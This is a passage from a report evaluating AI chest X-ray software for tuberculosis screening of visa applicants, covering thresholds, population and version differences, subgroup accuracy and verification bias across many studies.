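Whether clinics should test people in that row depends on how many of them have TB. In this sample, leaving them out would have spared 359 people without TB from testing and missed 24 with it, so testing them means about 15 wrong flags for each extra case found. On the illustrative costs used earlier, even an applicant who did not know whether they had TB would accept that, because their cost ratio was 29. But TB was far too common in this sample for it to be a guide to ordinary screening. A third of the people with suspicious X-rays had TB, compared with about 2% in CDC's training records. Adjusting for this raises the number of wrong flags per extra case from 15 to about 350. That is well above the cost ratio of 95 for the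 authority and applicants together, and just below the ratio of 400 for an authority counting only its own costs.

The figure of 350 is probably too high for people being examined for the first time, because many of CDC's suspicious X-rays came from applicants who had already been treated and rarely still had active disease. Even a figure several times lower could exceed what an applicant would accept.

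Past TB led to wrong flags, but people with a history of TB were also more likely to have it at the time of screening (99 of 251, or 39%, in the culture sample, compared with 29% of the others). All three products were worse at telling who was ill among people with such a history. An accurate reading matters most for these people, who are at higher risk and whose lungs are harder to interpret, yet the scores were less informative for them. CAD4TB also did worse with people whose smears were negative (AUC 0.66) than with people whose smears were positive (0.82). The accuracy estimates were also lower for women, people without symptoms, and immigrants as opposed to refugees, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

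The culture standard is also fallible. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 people in South Africa who lived with someone with drug-resistant TB, for a median of 4.6 years. Among those who scored above the recommended threshold but tested negative on routine sputum testing, more than 30% were later diagnosed with TB, either through more thorough sputum tests or during the follow-up. Some apparent false positives may therefore be early signs of TB. The proportion is likely to be much lower among visa applicants, who are at less risk than people living with a TB patient. The routine test in South Africa also used a single sputum sample, while American rules require three.

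### CDC's model

CDC has few ways to check that radiologists abroad have read X-rays correctly, according to AuntMinnie's *CDC considers chest x-ray AI for TB screening program*. Lee and colleagues built a model to help, starting with 327,650 X-rays from American immigration examinations. They removed 52,523 that belonged to children under 15 and 107,115 that their software could not read, which left 168,012. If CDC used such a model to supervise clinics, a clinic whose files the software often could not open would go mostly unchecked.

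CDC chose radiologists' entries on the American examination form as the model's training standard because only 1,551 of the 168,012 X-rays came from people who had active TB at the time. Most people with suspicious X-rays had already been treated for TB or had negative sputum tests, so a typical X-ray labeled suspicious is close to that of a healthy person with a scar. In the training set, only about 1 in 48 of the X-rays labeled suspicious came from someone with active disease.

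On 8,000 test images, half of them suspicious, the model had an AUC of 0.97, a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%. These results measure agreement with radiologists, so they cannot be compared directly with the commercial products' much lower results under the culture standard. Lee and colleagues point out that such models tend to perform worse when checked against laboratory tests, and they decline to say whether theirs meets WHO's targets. The test set included 712 X-rays from people with active TB, but the published results omit the share of these that the model flagged, which would have been useful even with verification bias.

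The test images may also have been easier to classify than ordinary ones. Most of the suspicious ones came from IOM's quality-control programme and from a few clinics that see many people with TB. Infiltrates, the cloudy patches that often accompany active disease, appeared in 60% of the suspicious test images but in only 31% of the suspicious training images. Thin lines, which can be scars, were more common in training. A related CDC model trained to identify each type of abnormality was much better at recognising infiltrates (AUC 0.93) than thin lines (0.78). The sensitivity of 89% is therefore probably higher than CDC would see in routine use, where thin lines make up about half of the findings radiologists consider suspicious.

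### A threshold for counting X-rays

CDC chose two thresholds for the model, which Lee and colleagues call the "J" and "count" operating points. The J point maximises Youden's J and is meant to classify individual images well. The count point makes the number of images the model flags match the number radiologists call suspicious.

The purposes need different thresholds because suspicious X-rays are uncommon. If 470 of 10,000 X-rays are suspicious (4.7%), the model at the J threshold flags about 418 of them, plus 667 of the other 9,530, for a total of 1,085. If CDC compared that total with a clinic's reports, a clinic that had read every image correctly would seem to have missed more than 600. The count is right only when the model wrongly flags as many images as it misses, which requires a higher threshold. CDC's count threshold came within 2% of the true number on the test images, with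 a margin of error from 8% too few to 6% too many.

A model can flag the correct number of X-rays and still misclassify many of them. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, a model would flag 282 of the 470 suspicious images and 188 of the others. The total would be correct, but 376 images would be in the wrong group. Picking 470 images at random would also give the correct total, but only about 22 of them would be suspicious. A clinic that used the count threshold to decide which applicants should give sputum could miss a large share of the X-rays that a radiologist would find suspicious.

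The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on how common suspicious X-rays are. At a clinic where only 100 in 10,000 images are suspicious, the same hypothetical model would flag about 255, so a clinic that had read every image correctly would appear to have missed many. At a clinic where 1,500 in 10,000 are suspicious, the model would flag about 1,070. If that clinic had overlooked 400 suspicious images and reported only 1,100, the two counts would nearly match and the missed images could go unnoticed. CDC could avoid this by setting a separate count threshold for each clinic or country. Lee and colleagues suggest stratifying the checks this way, but they list choosing thresholds by country or facility as an unsolved problem.

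They also suggest raising an alert when the model's count differs from a clinic's by more than about 10%. That might work for a batch of 10,000 but not for a small clinic. In a batch of 500, with only 23 or 24 suspicious images, the hypothetical model's count would fall outside that limit by chance alone about half the time.

CDC plans to follow up an alert by first reviewing the images that the clinic reported as normal and the model rated most suspicious. This is a good way to find missed cases, but it would not find healthy people whom a clinic had wrongly sent for sputum tests, even if an unusually high count had set off the alert. The project's code page, CDC's *Harnessing Machine Learning to Eliminate Tuberculosis*, describes the focus as "ensuring that TB is caught as often as possible". CDC could also use the scores to review images that a clinic called suspicious and the model rated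 as clear. This could be the most useful thing the model does for applicants who have no right to a second reading, but it would help them only if the review happened before their culture results came back.

### Newer versions and later use

It is unclear whether CDC has adopted the model. In the 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues said that it was not intended for decisions about individual applicants and needed a further validation study with manual review before it could support quality control. AuntMinnie reported that CDC was considering it. The UK government's *AI Strategy Development* states that CDC had already adopted AI to detect TB on chest X-rays, but this is a second-hand summary of CDC's published examples and does not fit the paper's cautious description. CDC's overview of its AI work counts 103 uses at the end of 2025 and does not name the X-ray model, but the omission is weak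 evidence because individual uses are listed in a separate federal inventory.

Qure.ai has since replaced qXR version 2 with version 3, and Delft Imaging has replaced CAD4TB version 6 with version 7. In the South African household study, CAD4TB 7.0, qXR 3.0 and a Lunit product had AUCs of 0.87, 0.88 and 0.91 for finding people who had TB at the start of the study. Only 23 people did, too few to rank the products, but the results suggest that the large gap between Lunit and the others in the migrant archive may not have lasted. The thresholds in the migrant archive study apply to the older versions, so a clinic should not assume that 0.19 on the current qXR would match a radiologist.

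New studies on migrants' X-rays have begun to appear. Day (2025), in *M42 study highlights positive performance of AI model for tuberculosis screening*, describes how the technology company M42 worked with a screening centre in Abu Dhabi to test its own model on more than a million images. An independent comparison of current products on images like IOM's would be more useful to a visa authority choosing between them.

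UNRIC's *IOM and Novo Nordisk AI-powered health screenings for people on the move* reports that IOM is introducing Qure.ai's X-ray analysis in health facilities that it and national authorities run, starting in East Africa. On IOM's stored X-rays, an earlier version of Qure.ai's software, qXR, missed more than two in five TB cases at the routine default threshold. IOM could run the version it is installing on the same images to see what the new default misses before any clinic relies on it.

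## How the same threshold behaves in other populations, products and software versions

*Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that version 2 of Qure.ai's qXR caught 90.3% of cases at a threshold of 0.61 on X-rays from three TB screening centres in Dhaka. On the migrants' X-rays that Gelaw and colleagues studied, the same version caught only 56.7% at 0.55, although a lower threshold should catch more. The two studies differed in their populations, their images and how they identified cases, all of which affect the share of cases caught at a given threshold.

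### What changes from one place to the next

A distribution shift is a difference between the people or images a system was tuned on and those it is used on. Several kinds of shift affect how a fixed threshold performs, and they often occur together.

If only the prevalence changes, a threshold's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But a threshold that suits a chest clinic can still be much too low for a visa centre, as in the decision-theory example.

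Cases found by screening can also be milder. These people may feel well and have only a small lesion, while people who go to a clinic with a bad cough often have advanced disease that is easy to see on an X-ray. The milder cases get lower scores, so a fixed threshold misses more of them.

Healed TB and other lung diseases raise the scores of people who do not have active TB. A fixed threshold therefore wrongly flags more people in populations where these conditions are more common, even if it catches just as many cases.

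A product's accuracy may also depend on the X-ray machine. In the Vietnamese campaign that Codlin and colleagues studied, the images came from two machines. OXIPIT's product had an AUC of 0.77 on one machine's images and 0.65 on the other's, and DeepTek's dropped from 0.81 to 0.72. Lunit's product did about equally well on both. But the machines X-rayed different groups of people, and 19% of one group had TB compared with 6% of the other, so the equipment may not explain the whole gap.

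A software update can immediately change everyone's scores, even when the people and the machine stay the same. Whether the same threshold then leads to more missed cases or more people wrongly flagged depends on how the developer rebuilt the scale.

A comparison of two hospitals shows how large the combined effect can be. Qin, Sander and colleagues (2019), in *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, ran CAD4TB version 6 on X-rays of 515 outpatients in Nepal and 681 in Cameroon. At a threshold of 63, sensitivity was 95% and specificity 69% in Nepal, compared with 67% and 93% in Cameroon. Suppose two visa clinics used this same threshold, had these error rates and each screened 10,000 applicants, 30 of them with TB. The clinic with Nepal's rates would miss one or two cases and wrongly flag about 3,090 people, while the clinic with Cameroon's rates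 would miss ten cases and wrongly flag about 700.

Differences between the Nepalese and Cameroonian patients probably contributed to the different results at the same threshold. About 19% of the Nepalese patients had been treated for TB before, compared with 3% in Cameroon, which would raise the scores of people without TB in Nepal. People with TB also had higher scores in Nepal (a median of 86, compared with 77 in Cameroon), which suggests that their disease was easier to see. The difference in specificity is well established, but the difference in sensitivity is less certain because only 15 of the Cameroonian patients had TB.

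### One product, five thresholds

CAD4TB version 7 has the most comparable results. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) combined data from five projects that looked for TB in South African communities between 2016 and 2023. It compared 501 people with TB and 938 without. At the developer's threshold of 50, the software missed 190 of the 501 cases. To catch 90% of the 501 cases, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 5, where the software wrongly flagged 55% of the people without TB.

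*Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues, 2024) used Lesotho's national prevalence survey, which X-rayed 17,070 people and found 142 cases. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* used images of 774 people, 258 of them with TB, from South Africa's national survey. The table adds results from Dhaka and Viet Nam and shows the threshold at which the software reached about 90% sensitivity or, in Viet Nam, matched an experienced reader.

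| Setting | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka, people with symptoms | 50 | 89.9% | 72.8% |
| Viet Nam, mobile screening | 46.7 | 95.5% | 45.3% |
| Lesotho, national survey | 13 | 89.7% | 74.2% |
| South Africa, five community projects | 5 | 90.4% | 44.9% |
| South Africa, national survey | 3 | 89.9% | 55.7% |

A threshold of 50 would be reasonable in Dhaka but would catch only 64% of cases in the South African national survey. The two South African results are not independent, because the five projects appear to include the national survey, but the gap between South Africa and Dhaka is too large to be due to chance. A difference in disease severity is a likely cause, since everyone in the Dhaka sample had symptoms, while 57% of the people with TB in Scott and colleagues' data had none.

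The cases that a higher threshold misses may also be less infectious. Scott and colleagues had detailed tests for 131 people with TB and judged 44 of them probably infectious, because they had visible bacteria in their sputum, coughed out live bacteria, or were new cases with cavities in the lungs. A threshold of 17 caught 41 of these 44 (93%), compared with 80% of all cases. This gives a screening authority that mainly wants to keep infectious travellers out a reason to accept a somewhat higher threshold, but applicants whose early TB is missed would go untreated. The result may overstate the software's performance, since cavities are both a sign of infectiousness and easy to see on an X-ray.

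Scott and colleagues' cost estimates show how a programme could choose a poor threshold by comparing only the cost per case treated. They modelled screening 10,000 people with a TB prevalence of 1%, followed by an Xpert test for everyone flagged. Each case found and put on treatment cost $2,207 at the default threshold of 50 and $3,745 at a threshold of 5. But the default led to 40 diagnoses among the 100 people with TB, compared with 59 at the lower threshold. The model left out the infections that each missed case would cause.

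### How the search for cases shapes the result

The specificities in the table are harder to compare than the thresholds. In Lesotho, as in most prevalence surveys, only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray gave sputum, and the survey established the TB status of 31% of participants. Vanobberghen and colleagues tried six ways of handling the rest, which gave estimates of TB prevalence from 0.83% to 2.72%. They chose to count people who had not qualified for a sputum test as free of TB, and to fill in likely results for those who had qualified but had not been tested. This added thousands of people with clear lungs to the calculation. The South African studies left most people like this out, so verification bias makes their specificity look worse than it would be in use.

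Like the migrants' records, the survey may still overstate sensitivity. Vanobberghen and colleagues found that counting everyone without a result as healthy gave similar figures, and they recommend that other countries reuse their own surveys in this way. This would be a cheap way for an authority to start if the country had run a survey and its visa applicants resembled its general population.

In *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, Mungai, Ong‘angò and colleagues (2022) ran CAD4TB version 6 on 61,848 images from Kenya's 2016 survey. Only 14.5% of the people had given sputum, and 298 had confirmed TB. The researchers used a latent class model, which estimates each person's unknown true TB status from the scores, clinical officers' readings, symptoms, personal characteristics and any sputum results. In this model, a threshold of 55 gave 95%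 sensitivity and 83% specificity, better than the 95% and 80% that WHO then considered optimal. The AUC was 0.97.

These are among the best results for any CAD product, and the population, in which clinical officers judged 81% of X-rays normal, was closer to a visa intake than a chest clinic is. But the results depend on assumptions about the 52,000 or so people without a sputum test. The same model gave an estimate of 44% for the clinical officers' sensitivity, with a plausible range of 24% to 66%, so estimates of missed cases could be far off. Accuracy also varied by group, and at the threshold of 55, specificity was only about 38% to 70% among older people and people who had had TB before.

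TB was rare in the London archive, which makes it the closest match to visa screening in that respect. *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs* (Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues, 2018) tested CAD4TB version 5 on 38,961 X-rays from a mobile unit that visited homeless people, prisoners and people with drug or alcohol problems between 2005 and 2010. Only 87 of them, or 0.22%, had TB. At a threshold of 39.8, the software caught 83 cases and flagged 17,218 people without TB, whose X-rays a human would then have had to read. Catching the last four cases would have meant flagging about 10,300 more people, or roughly 2,600 for each case.

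Version 5 caught a smaller share of tuberculosis cases in rural South Africa than in London. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in a community screening project in KwaZulu-Natal. At a threshold of 40, it caught 79 of 99 cases, or 80%, compared with 95% in London. Its specificity was 57%, close to the 56% in London.

Part of this gap probably arises because the South African project searched for cases more thoroughly. In London a radiographer read the X-rays, and the cases were people whom doctors then decided to treat, so someone with TB whose lungs looked nearly clear would seldom have been counted. The South African team took sputum from people with scores as low as 26, so it found cases that were harder to see. The London figure of 95% is therefore likely to be too high. Thirona, which developed the software, was also one of the institutions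 behind the London study.

### Twelve products on the same images

Researchers in the South African survey study ran 12 products on the same 774 X-rays and found that, as in Viet Nam, the products needed very different thresholds. To catch 80% of cases, JF Healthcare's product needed a threshold of 0.75 and Epcon's XrayAME needed 0.05. At 0.5, which some manufacturers recommend, Nexus's product caught 89% of cases and qXR caught 81%, but XrayAME and Oxipit's ChestEye caught fewer than half.

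They also tested the South African images at thresholds that Codlin and colleagues had matched to an experienced reader in Viet Nam, where all three products had caught 95.5% of cases. With the same software versions, qXR caught 83% of cases in the South African images, InferVision's product 76% and CAD4TB 66%. Sensitivity fell by a different amount for each product, so an authority could not use one product's drop in a new country to predict another's.

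Products also differed when the researchers set each threshold to catch about 90% of TB cases. Lunit's product wrongly flagged 32% of the people without TB, CAD4TB 44% and XrayAME 63%. If an authority required only 90% sensitivity and let each clinic buy its own software, applicants without TB at one clinic could be twice as likely to need a sputum test as those at another.

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) tests seven products on outpatients in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Viet Nam. All the participants had had a cough for at least two weeks, so the results are a better guide for clinics than for visa centres.

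### When the version changes and the threshold stays

Delft Imaging updates CAD4TB about once a year. The Stop TB Partnership compared versions 6 and 7 in preliminary figures for its training course. At a threshold of 50, version 6 detected 97% of cases and saved 30% of Xpert tests, while version 7 detected 90% and saved 52%. A programme that installed the update without changing its threshold would have missed 10% of cases instead of 3%, while running fewer Xpert tests. At a threshold of 70, however, the update raised sensitivity from 80% to 85%.

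Fehr and colleagues ran three software versions on the X-rays of the same 9,912 people. The table shows how each version would have performed at a threshold of 40, and the threshold at which each would have come closest to a senior radiologist's sensitivity of 81%.

| CAD4TB version | Median score | Sensitivity at 40 | Specificity at 40 | Participants flagged at 40 | Threshold matching the radiologist |
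|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 27.0% | 40 |
| 6 | 35 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 45.9% | 47 |
| 7 | 11 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 10.3% | 20 |

A programme that kept the threshold at 40 through both updates would have missed 20 of the 99 cases with version 5, 11 with version 6 and 33 with version 7. Version 7 was less sensitive than version 6 at every threshold, unlike in the Stop TB Partnership's figures. A clinic therefore can't safely use another programme's experience to predict even whether an update will raise or lower sensitivity.

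Newer versions often distinguish people with TB from those without it better. Qin and colleagues' 2022 study in Dhaka found that CAD4TB's AUC rose from 0.82 in version 6 to 0.90 in version 7, and qXR's from 0.87 in version 2 to 0.91 in version 3. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* reports a rise in CAD4TB's specificity at 90% sensitivity from 55% to 65%, using data from South Africa and Lesotho. Fehr and colleagues found almost no improvement, with AUCs of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80 for three versions, but their 99 cases were too few to rule out a modest improvement.

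A better software version can still make a programme worse if nobody adjusts the threshold. The qXR update in Dhaka was harmless, because sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 stayed at about 93% while the share of Xpert tests saved rose from 51% to 58%. For CAD4TB, the median score of people without TB fell from 53 to 9.6, so the old threshold was no longer equivalent in the new version. Fehr and colleagues note that developers treat the changes between versions as proprietary. They want regulators to make companies disclose them and advise users on how to adapt.

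In visa screening, a software update could give two applicants with identical X-rays different results a week apart, and neither they nor the authority might know why. The authority could guard against this without collecting sputum if a clinic ran both versions on its stored images and picked the new threshold that flags the same share of people as the old one. In KwaZulu-Natal, the three thresholds that matched the radiologist flagged 27%, 24% and 34% of participants, while leaving the threshold at 40 flagged between 10% and 46%. Matching the share flagged would not show whether the new version finds more cases, but it would prevent the largest unexpected changes in how many people are flagged.

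### The people whom the scores fit worst

Accuracy falls for the same groups in study after study. The table compares each group's AUC with everyone else's. The Zambian figures come from *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024). For that study, a team mostly from Google tested the company's model on 1,827 people in Lusaka. The South African figures come from Scott and colleagues, and the Vietnamese figures come from Codlin and colleagues.

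| Group | Setting and product | AUC in the group | AUC in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous TB | Viet Nam, qXR | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Previous TB | South Africa, CAD4TB | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Previous TB | Zambia, Google's model | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Older people (55 and over) | Viet Nam, CAD4TB | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Older people (over 55) | South Africa, CAD4TB | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| People with HIV | South Africa, CAD4TB | 0.76 | 0.85 |
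| People with HIV | Zambia, Google's model | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Previous TB mostly causes wrong flags. In the South African survey, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flagged 63% of people who had had TB before and 13% of those who had not. These people had symptoms or abnormal X-rays, so both rates would be lower among ordinary applicants, but an applicant with a scar from past TB would still be at a large disadvantage. Radiologists have the same difficulty. In Dhaka, their specificity was 38% for people with a history of TB and 67% for others.

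HIV also leads to missed cases, because people with both infections often have X-rays that look normal or not typical of TB. At the same threshold, Google's model caught 82% of TB cases among people with HIV and 90% among those without. The evidence on HIV is less consistent than the evidence on previous TB. In the South African survey, which included 142 people with HIV, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. American entry rules partly make up for this weakness by requiring a sputum sample from any applicant with known HIV, whatever the X-ray shows, but this does not help applicants who do not know they have it.

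Age is partly a stand-in for HIV and previous TB. Older people have had more time to catch TB and recover from it. In Zambia, the weaker results among people aged 40 to 65 became less marked when the researchers left out those with HIV or previous TB.

Results are less clear for people without symptoms, who presumably include most visa applicants. Scott and colleagues found a lower AUC for them, 0.79 against 0.85. Codlin and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the seven best products they tested.

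### Does only the threshold need retuning?

Some of these results support the more optimistic view that a local threshold adjustment will fix poor performance in a new country if the software still ranks people well there. At the shared threshold of 63, the Nepalese and Cameroonian hospitals had very different error rates. When the researchers lowered the Cameroonian threshold to 48, sensitivity there was 93% and specificity 70%, almost the same as in Nepal at 63. The AUCs were also similar, at 0.90 in Cameroon and 0.87 in Nepal.

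The Zambian study shows that a local adjustment can carry over to new patients. Kazemzadeh and colleagues first ran a pilot with 493 people and fixed a threshold meant to favour sensitivity, with WHO's targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity in mind. In the next 1,827 people, it gave 87% sensitivity and 70% specificity. That shortfall is small compared with the drop from 95.5% to 66% when CAD4TB's Vietnamese threshold was applied to South African X-rays.

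The AUCs only partly support the optimistic view. CAD4TB version 7 had an AUC of 0.80 in KwaZulu-Natal, 0.82 in Viet Nam, 0.83 in the five South African projects and 0.90 in Dhaka. All are far better than chance, so the software's ability to rank people does carry over. But adjusting the threshold to catch 90% of cases in both Dhaka and the South African projects equalised only the sensitivity, not the specificity. The software still wrongly flagged 55% of people without TB in the South African projects, compared with 27% in Dhaka.

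Retuning also can't do much for people with scarred lungs, because the software's scores don't reliably separate old scars from new disease. In the South African survey, qXR needed a threshold of 0.14 to catch 90% of cases among people who had never had TB, and 0.34 among those who had. Using both thresholds would be fairer than applying 0.14 to everyone, but the software would still wrongly flag 34% of people who had never had TB and 67% of those who had.

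Verification bias probably explains some of the variation in AUC. The AUCs were 0.90 in London and 0.97 in Kenya, where the researchers included everyone. Visa applicants are mostly healthy, so for most of them the ranking is probably good enough and the threshold is the main thing to get right. The ranking is least likely to be good enough for the minority with old lung damage or HIV.

### One threshold for applicants from dozens of countries

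If an authority set one score for every clinic, an applicant's chances of being wrongly flagged, or of having their TB caught, would still depend on how common old TB is where they live, which machine took the image and which software version the clinic had installed. To achieve the same sensitivity everywhere, or the same number of wrong flags per case found, the authority would have to set different scores in different places.

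Entry rules already treat applicants differently by country. The United Kingdom requires certificates only from people who have lived in listed countries, and the American blood test for children depends on the TB rate where they apply. Setting thresholds by country might still look like discrimination by nationality, but a stronger objection is that nationality is a crude guide to what is on an X-ray. For the software's purposes, a thirty-year-old with clear lungs from a high-TB country is more like a thirty-year-old from a low-TB country than like a seventy-year-old neighbour with a scar.

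The authority would also struggle to find enough cases. Australia's screening abroad found 632 active cases in 2023, which would be about 13 per country if they were spread evenly over 50 countries. In Cameroon, 15 cases gave an estimated sensitivity of 67%, with a confidence interval of 38% to 88%. A threshold for each country based on so few cases would be very imprecise, and by the time the authority had collected more, the manufacturer would probably have released another version.

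It would be more practical to use the same product and version in all clinics, check the share of applicants flagged at each one, and combine cases from many countries to set thresholds for groups whose X-rays differ in known ways. People who have had TB before are the obvious group, if applicants report it honestly. Sung and colleagues tested separate thresholds by age and sex, which a clinic can read from a passport.

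## Screening studies that also tested people with low scores

An authority can learn how many cases a threshold misses only by testing people the software would have cleared, and most screening projects don't test them. In Uganda's national survey, 36,012 of 41,154 people had a clear X-ray and no symptoms, so nobody asked them for sputum. *Accuracy and Incremental Yield of the Chest X-Ray in Screening for Tuberculosis* reports that X-rays and symptoms together had a sensitivity of 100%, but the figure had to be 100% because the survey could not find cases among people with neither sign.

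Testing a few people with clear X-rays does little to show how many cases screening misses if staff choose whom to test. *A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam* covers 339,247 people without symptoms. Health workers tested 1,511 of them despite a normal X-ray, and 112 (7.4%) had TB. If that rate held for everyone with a normal X-ray and no symptoms, the programme would have missed about 24,000 cases while finding 1,440. It is much more likely that staff had some other reason to suspect TB in the people they tested.

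Trials can also leave people with low scores untested. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, screened 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa and compared two ways of using CAD4TB. Screening with the software alone found 69 (94.5%) of the 73 cases found by at least one of the two methods. That percentage is not a sensitivity, because neither method included collecting sputum from people with the lowest scores.

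### Lowering the threshold in Uganda

Sung and colleagues tested people with much lower scores. From June 2022 to March 2024 they put up tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs around Kampala and X-rayed people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. The software qXR (version 3.2) scored 52,835 people. For the first month the team asked for sputum only from people who scored above the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5. They then lowered the threshold to 0.2, and four months later to 0.1, partly to use spare laboratory capacity for research.

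| Score | Share of people screened | People with a valid Xpert result | Positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 83.1% | None | Unknown |
| 0.1 to 0.49 | 11.6% | 4,587 | 55 (1.2%) |
| 0.5 to 0.89 | 3.1% | 1,482 | 55 (3.7%) |
| 0.9 and over | 2.3% | 1,148 | 272 (23.7%) |

If the team had kept the default threshold, they would have missed at least 55 of the 382 cases they found.

Sung and colleagues estimated accuracy from the 45,758 people screened after the last change. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR had a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. At 0.1, its sensitivity was 89.9% and its specificity 83.6%. Three earlier evaluations of the same product found specificities from under 50% to 62% at a sensitivity of 90%. Sung and colleagues attribute the difference to verification bias, because the earlier studies counted only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays. The higher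 specificity is good news for a visa authority, because most of its applicants have clear lungs.

### The people nobody tested

The sensitivities are less certain than the specificities because nobody tested the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them would have had a positive Xpert result, a rate they took from an analysis of another Ugandan project, which had tested everyone. The group is so large that even this low rate accounts for about a tenth of all the estimated cases.

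| Assumed share with TB among people scoring below 0.1 | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Sensitivity at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| 0.3% | 65.6% | 74.5% |

Specificity hardly changes between the two rows, because even at 0.3% almost everyone with a low score is healthy. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.83. The higher rate is Uganda's estimated national prevalence, which is pessimistic because it implies that a person with a nearly clear X-ray is as likely to have TB as the average adult. If the true rate were 0.05%, the lowest that Sung and colleagues considered, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 would be about 95%. The same threshold could therefore miss one case in twenty or one in four, depending on the TB rate among people with low scores, which nobody in the project measured.

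Among 100,000 applicants, 300 of whom have TB, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 produces about 345 extra wrong flags for each extra case found, using the sensitivities in the first row. (The earlier example, which used rounded figures, gave 332.) With those in the second row it produces about 420, so lowering the threshold looks less worthwhile. But testing everyone looks more worthwhile, because the people cleared at 0.1 would include about 77 cases rather than 30. Finding each additional case would take roughly 1,100 tests on healthy people, rather than 2,800.

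Settling the question would take a fairly large sample. Testing 10,000 people with scores below 0.1 would find about 10 cases if the rate were 0.1% and about 30 if it were 0.3%, enough to distinguish the two rates. At WHO's assumed price of $13 a test, that would cost $130,000. Laboratories can reduce the cost by pooling, which means testing a mixture of sputum from several people and retesting them individually only if the mixture is positive. In pools of eight, the 10,000 people would need fewer than 1,500 tests, costing less than $20,000.

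### Studies that took sputum from everyone

A few studies have asked every participant for sputum, whatever the score. Their results vary widely.

| People tested | Cases | Product and threshold | Cases caught | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,399 men in a Brazilian prison | 139 | Lunit, 42.8 | 88% | 70% |
| 483 people in South Africa living with a TB patient | 23 | Lunit, 15 | 87% | 86% |
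| Same 483 people | 23 | CAD4TB, 50 | 70% | 93% |
| Same 483 people | 23 | qXR, 0.5 | 57% | 94% |
| 537 South African diabetes patients | 8 | CAD4TB, 60 | 38% | 98% |

The prison study is the largest of these. Salindri, Bampi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an ultra-portable X-ray system with automated interpretation*, tested each man's sputum by Xpert and culture. At a threshold of 42.8, the software flagged 123 of the 139 men with TB. The 16 it missed had few bacteria in their sputum, while it flagged all 47 men with medium or high amounts. This fits the South African finding that software misses less infectious cases more often. Sensitivity was 86% among men without symptoms, who made up most of the cases, and about 93% among those with symptoms.

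The prison results also allow a rough check of the Ugandan assumption, though the products, thresholds and populations all differ. Of the 2,300 men who scored at or below the threshold, 0.7% had TB, about a sixth of the rate in the whole group. If the same ratio held in Uganda, about 0.15% of the people with the lowest scores would have TB, and qXR's sensitivity at 0.5 would be about 75%.

Lunit's default threshold of 15 would have been useless in that prison because about three quarters of the men without TB scored 15 or more. Their median score was 29, compared with 1.4 among the South Africans in the table who never developed TB. Most of the prisoners smoked, and the team used a portable X-ray machine, but the study can't show how much either contributed to the high scores.

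Results differed even within the same Brazilian programme. In *Combining Sputum Pooling and Automated Chest X-Ray Evaluation in Efficient Algorithms*, Bampi, Jung and colleagues (2026) used data from 3,998 men in two prisons, 288 of whom had TB. At a threshold of 40, specificity was only 53.5%. One Xpert test for every man would have found 239 cases, and one for each man scoring 40 or more would have found 212. The 49 cases that one test per man would have missed were found only in a second sample, 39 by Xpert and 10 by culture alone. A single sputum test therefore misses some cases whatever the threshold.

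The South African household study shows this more clearly. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, only 60% of participants could cough up a sample unaided, and testing a single such sample with Xpert detected 7 of the 23 cases. Measured against those 7 cases, qXR's sensitivity was 72%. When the researchers added samples that participants produced after inhaling salt mist, sensitivity fell to 57%. The Ugandan team used one unaided sample and no culture, so they probably missed mild cases and overstated sensitivity.

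The study followed people living with a TB patient for years, and almost all the lasting false alarms were in people who had had TB before. CAD4TB flagged 25 people who were never diagnosed with or treated for TB during that time, and qXR flagged 22. All of them had had TB before, as had 46 of the 53 such people flagged by Lunit.

A more detailed scan might have spared some of them. In *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, Esmail, Thienemann and colleagues (2026) used PET–CT, which shows the shape of a lesion and how active its cells are, to scan 250 symptom-free people from the same households. Over about five years, 12 of the 29 people whose scans suggested active TB received treatment for it, compared with 2 of the 30 whose scans showed only healed scars. PET–CT is far too expensive for routine screening, but these results suggest that a scar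 alone is weak grounds for a long delay.

The lowest sensitivity in the table comes from eight people with tuberculosis. *Sensitivity and specificity of tuberculosis screening tools in people with diabetes* (Janrode, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) found that CAD4TB detected three of them, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. The study's patients attended a clinic regularly, and doctors may already have diagnosed anyone with obvious disease. The same could be true of visa applicants who have recently had medical care.

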